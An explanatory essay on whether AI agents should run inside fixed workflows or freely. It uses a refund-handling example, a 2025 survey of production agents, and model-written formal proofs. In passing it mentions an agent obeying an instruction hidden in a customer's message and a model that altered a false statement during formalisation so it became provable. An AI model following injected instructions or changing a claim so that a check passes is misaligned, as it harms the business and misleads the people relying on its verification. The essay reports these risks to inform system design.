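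*The Case Against Building AI Agents Around LLM Reasoning* summarises a post by an unnamed developer who makes the bluntest case for fixed workflows. The developer considers models ready for production when they understand text, write it or call tools, but describes their reasoning as "an absolute minefield of hallucinations". In practice, these tasks are hard to separate from reasoning. If a customer writes that the second kettle was fine but the first one leaks, a model has to infer which order she means. A fixed workflow leaves less for the model to infer, but it can't remove the need for inference.

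Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, who had helped dozens of teams build such systems, gave more moderate advice in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024). The most successful teams they saw used simple patterns, and a single well-designed model call was enough for many products. They distinguished agents from workflows, in which "predefined code paths" direct the model and its tools. They recommended workflows for well-defined tasks that need consistency, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the steps.

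The programmer Simon Willison had complained that people use the word "agent" in many senses and assume everyone shares theirs. In his blog post *Building effective agents*, he praised the article for choosing one definition and keeping to it. Spring AI, a programming framework, adopted the same distinction in its documentation, *Building Effective Agents*.

Fixed workflows can still be elaborate. A developer can chain several calls, with a check in code between them, or have the model sort messages into types and send each type to its own prompt. A developer can also ask the same question several times and use the most common answer. If a model classifies a message correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority answer from three calls is right about 90% of the time.

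### A refund request, built two ways

Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days and wants a person to approve any over $100. A customer writes that the $40 kettle she bought three weeks ago leaks, and asks for her money back. A workflow might handle every such message as follows:

1. Code confirms that the customer has logged in, and fetches her orders.
2. The model reads the message and fills in a form with the type of request and the order it concerns. It has to choose from a list, and one of the choices is "unclear".
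3. Code checks that the order is hers, that it is no more than 30 days old, that she has had no refund for it, and that it cost no more than $100.
4. If everything passes, code pays the refund. Otherwise it sends the case to a member of staff.
5. The model drafts a reply, and code inserts the amount.

An agent would get the shop's written policy and four tools, for looking up orders, tracking deliveries, paying refunds and messaging customers. The model would pick a tool, get the result and pick again until it decided the job was done.

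| Situation | Workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle is three weeks old | Pays $40 | Very probably pays $40 |
| She ordered it 34 days ago, but it arrived ten days late | Sends the case to staff | Can check the delivery and make an exception |
| The payment goes through, but the tool reports an error | Follows whatever rule the programmer wrote for errors | May pay again |

The workflow can fail at step 2. If the customer bought two kettles and the model picks the wrong one, the checks in step 3 won't catch the mistake, because both orders are hers. The workflow also performs poorly in situations its designers didn't foresee. They can add a rule for late deliveries, then others for gifts and recalled products, but eventually the code becomes hard to follow.

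The agent can handle cases like these without a new rule, but it can fail in more ways. It may skip the date check, accept a false story, or follow an instruction that a customer has hidden in the message.

The two designs also differ in what developers can test. Step 3 has four yes-or-no conditions, which make 16 combinations, and a programmer can test them all in a moment. An agent that makes ten calls with four tools can choose them in 4^10 orders, or about a million, even before one counts what it writes in each call. Its developers can only test a sample of runs. If *n* independent runs all succeed, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate *f* is below the value at which such luck becomes unlikely:

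$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Developers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a claim of 99.9% success, and 300,000 for 99.999%. They would have to start again with each new model. Step 2 of the workflow also needs this kind of testing, but a mistake there can do only limited damage.

A company can estimate what an agent's flexibility would cost. Suppose it handles 10,000 requests a day, and a fixed workflow would send 15% of them to staff while an agent would send only 3%. If each case takes five minutes and staff cost $25 an hour, the agent saves 100 hours of staff time a day, or $2,500. But if the agent gets 1% of its other 9,700 cases wrong, at $40 each, its mistakes cost $3,880. The workflow is then cheaper, assuming staff catch any mistakes it makes. The agent is cheaper if its error rate is below about 0.64%. These numbers are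 invented, but they show why two sensible companies might choose differently and why a better model could change the decision.

Much of the workflow's safety comes from the checks in step 3, and a developer can give an agent the same checks by moving them into the refund tool. The agent can then take steps in any order, but the tool rejects a second refund or one above $100. Schluntz and Zhang similarly advise designing tools so that mistakes are hard to make. Their coding agent kept using the wrong file paths after it changed folders, so they rewrote the tool to accept only full paths, and the errors stopped. They describe sorting refund requests from other messages as a use for a workflow, and customer support that includes issuing refunds as a good use for an agent.

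*Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?* (2025) likewise proposes a middle way between restricting models to fixed functions and letting them write any code. Models would assemble solutions from components that developers already understand.

### What companies had built by late 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked developers what they had put into use. They interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey from 28 July to 29 October 2025. Of the 306 respondents, 86 described systems that were in production or on trial with real users, and the main results cover only those systems. Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

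| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| The system follows a predefined workflow | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The team prompts an off-the-shelf model and does not train it further | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The system runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| People check the output | 74% | 31 survey answers |

Pan and colleagues call all these systems agents, but most are workflows by Anthropic's definition. One system that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and identifies risks, in that order, though the model has some freedom within each step. Only one of the 20 teams let its system explore without such limits, and that team ran it in an isolated environment where changes had to pass automatic tests.

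The ten-step limit reflects how closely people supervise a system, but a model could still have chosen all ten steps. The paper's summary describes the 74% as depending primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods, and 52% also used a model as a judge.

The teams were cautious partly because prompts and tests tend to fit one model and can break with a newer one. One team kept an old model running alongside its replacement for this reason. Mistakes can also take a long time to show, and the insurance team learned of some only through lost money or delays to patients' approvals. In the survey, 38% ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their top priority, far more than chose compliance or governance. Yet of those who had compared their model-based system with ordinary software or human workers, 83% preferred the model-based system.

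The sample is far from random. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network and advertised the survey through Berkeley events, an online course and social media. Some companies didn't let their staff take part. Even with a random sample of 60, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The researchers treat the results as evidence of how developers approach the problem, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

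More fundamentally, the main results include only systems that reached users. The study can show that successful teams often use simple workflows, but failed projects may have used them just as often. So the teams' own explanations are better evidence that structure helps than the percentages are.

### Whether better models make the structure obsolete

Many of the teams Pan interviewed were using Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 or o3. The best models of late 2026 can complete software tasks that take a person days, so a workflow written for the older models may now limit a newer one. It may split up a job the newer model could do whole, or stop the model from following up on something unexpected.

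Earlier doubts about reasoning models quickly became outdated. *What role does LLM reasoning play for software tasks?*, a February 2025 article from the consultancy Thoughtworks, reported no case in which o1 did noticeably better at coding than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when given good information about the program. One reason for doubt was that reasoning models apparently couldn't look anything up while they reasoned. This matters in debugging, where each guess sends the programmer to another file. Models can now use tools while reasoning, so that objection no longer applies.

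Security researchers already let models make some of the decisions. Netskope's *When Mythos Owns The Loop* (2026) describes how the security company's team first had an OpenAI model hunt for bugs inside a scaffold that the team controlled, then gave a preview of Claude Mythos a harder job with more freedom. Mythos had to choose what to examine, prove each bug against a real system, and have a second copy of itself repeat the proof on clean machines. Because Netskope changed the model, the job and the setup together, its experience can't show how much the freedom helped.

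Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) directly compares four ways of using models to find logic bugs, which make a program break the unwritten rules of how it should behave. These bugs often don't cause a crash, so automatic tools tend to miss them. The simplest method worked best, which is good evidence that extra structure can be wasted effort, at least for this kind of task.

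The evidence from mathematics is more mixed. When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that it could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". By September 2026, Claude could write the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem largely on its own, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). But it used Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped to build. Prove2Me arranged the 29,500 intermediate theorems in a single tree, recorded which depended on which, and let agents work on different parts at once.

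Better models make only some of a workflow's structure unnecessary. A developer who splits a job into small steps because the model plans badly can remove the steps when it plans well. A shared record of finished work remains useful however capable the model is. So does a limit on payments, just as companies set spending limits for experienced employees.

It's also unclear how far these successes extend to handling refunds. No program can check whether an exception to the refund policy was fair, and when models were tried on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, where people had to judge the results, none met the standard expected of an employee.

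### Checking the result instead of the steps

A model needs much less supervision if the developer can reliably check the result. The simplest check is to run the code. Willison argued in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025) that an invented function is a minor problem. The program usually fails as soon as it tries to use one. Ordinary bugs, which he treats separately, are harder to find because a program with, for example, the wrong refund limit still runs without an error.

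A formal proof can rule out some of those too. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for a language model, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would then prefer that code to handwritten code.

Ten months later, in October 2026, a project with the company Theorem tried this on existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The project started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. These tests can't cover every possible input. There are about 10^24 possible ten-byte inputs, and a machine that tried a million a second would need 38 billion years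 to test them all.

The team turned the tests into statements about the compiled programs for Claude to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that the program ends normally for any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote them for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

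The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from a Russian technology site. Nobody could have supervised that work line by line. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

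The proofs concern compiled code, so they don't depend on a bug-free compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for a similar approach to ordinary PC software, in which experts guide the models.

The guarantee for the 123 libraries is narrow. It covers 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed in data, and it assumes a simplified model of Linux, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. Anthropic also couldn't prove some of the targets it tried. A program can avoid crashing and still give wrong answers. Claude went further with the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format, and proved that it follows the published standard.

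### What a proof leaves to people

When a model writes the proofs, people still have to decide what it should prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a valid proof can be about the wrong thing. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in such proofs. In one test they describe, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how a program called Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude's description passed every check, but it was close to the textbook version of the method and had little to do with Etcd's code. Descriptions by leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on whether they matched the real program.

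A model can also change the claim without anyone noticing. In another example, the researchers gave a model the false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The model translated the statement into Lean but made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

Even a true and relevant theorem can guarantee less than it seems to. A post on the blog kirancodes examines a compression program with a Lean-checked proof that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. That theorem alone does not guarantee that the program makes files smaller, because it would also hold for a program that returned every file unchanged at both steps.

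The refund tool shows how a developer might use a proof anyway. Let *P* be the price of an order and *R* the amount the shop has already paid back on it. The tool pays a further positive amount *a* only if

$$R + a \le P$$

and then adds *a* to *R*. At the start *R* is zero, and no payment can take it above *P*, so the shop never pays back more than the customer spent. This holds for any number of calls in any order, however confused the agent is. But it assumes that the tool finishes one call before it starts the next. If two calls read *R* at the same moment, each could pay the full price. Tolmach and Klaus raise the same kind of question about programs that do several things at once, where someone must decide which operations count as a single step before a proof means anything.

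With that settled, the shop can let an agent handle late deliveries and unusual requests without risking more than the price of each order. The shop still can't prove that a kettle leaked. For judgments like that, some of the teams Pan interviewed have a model rate its confidence in each answer, send the low-confidence answers to experts, and have people check a random sample of the rest.
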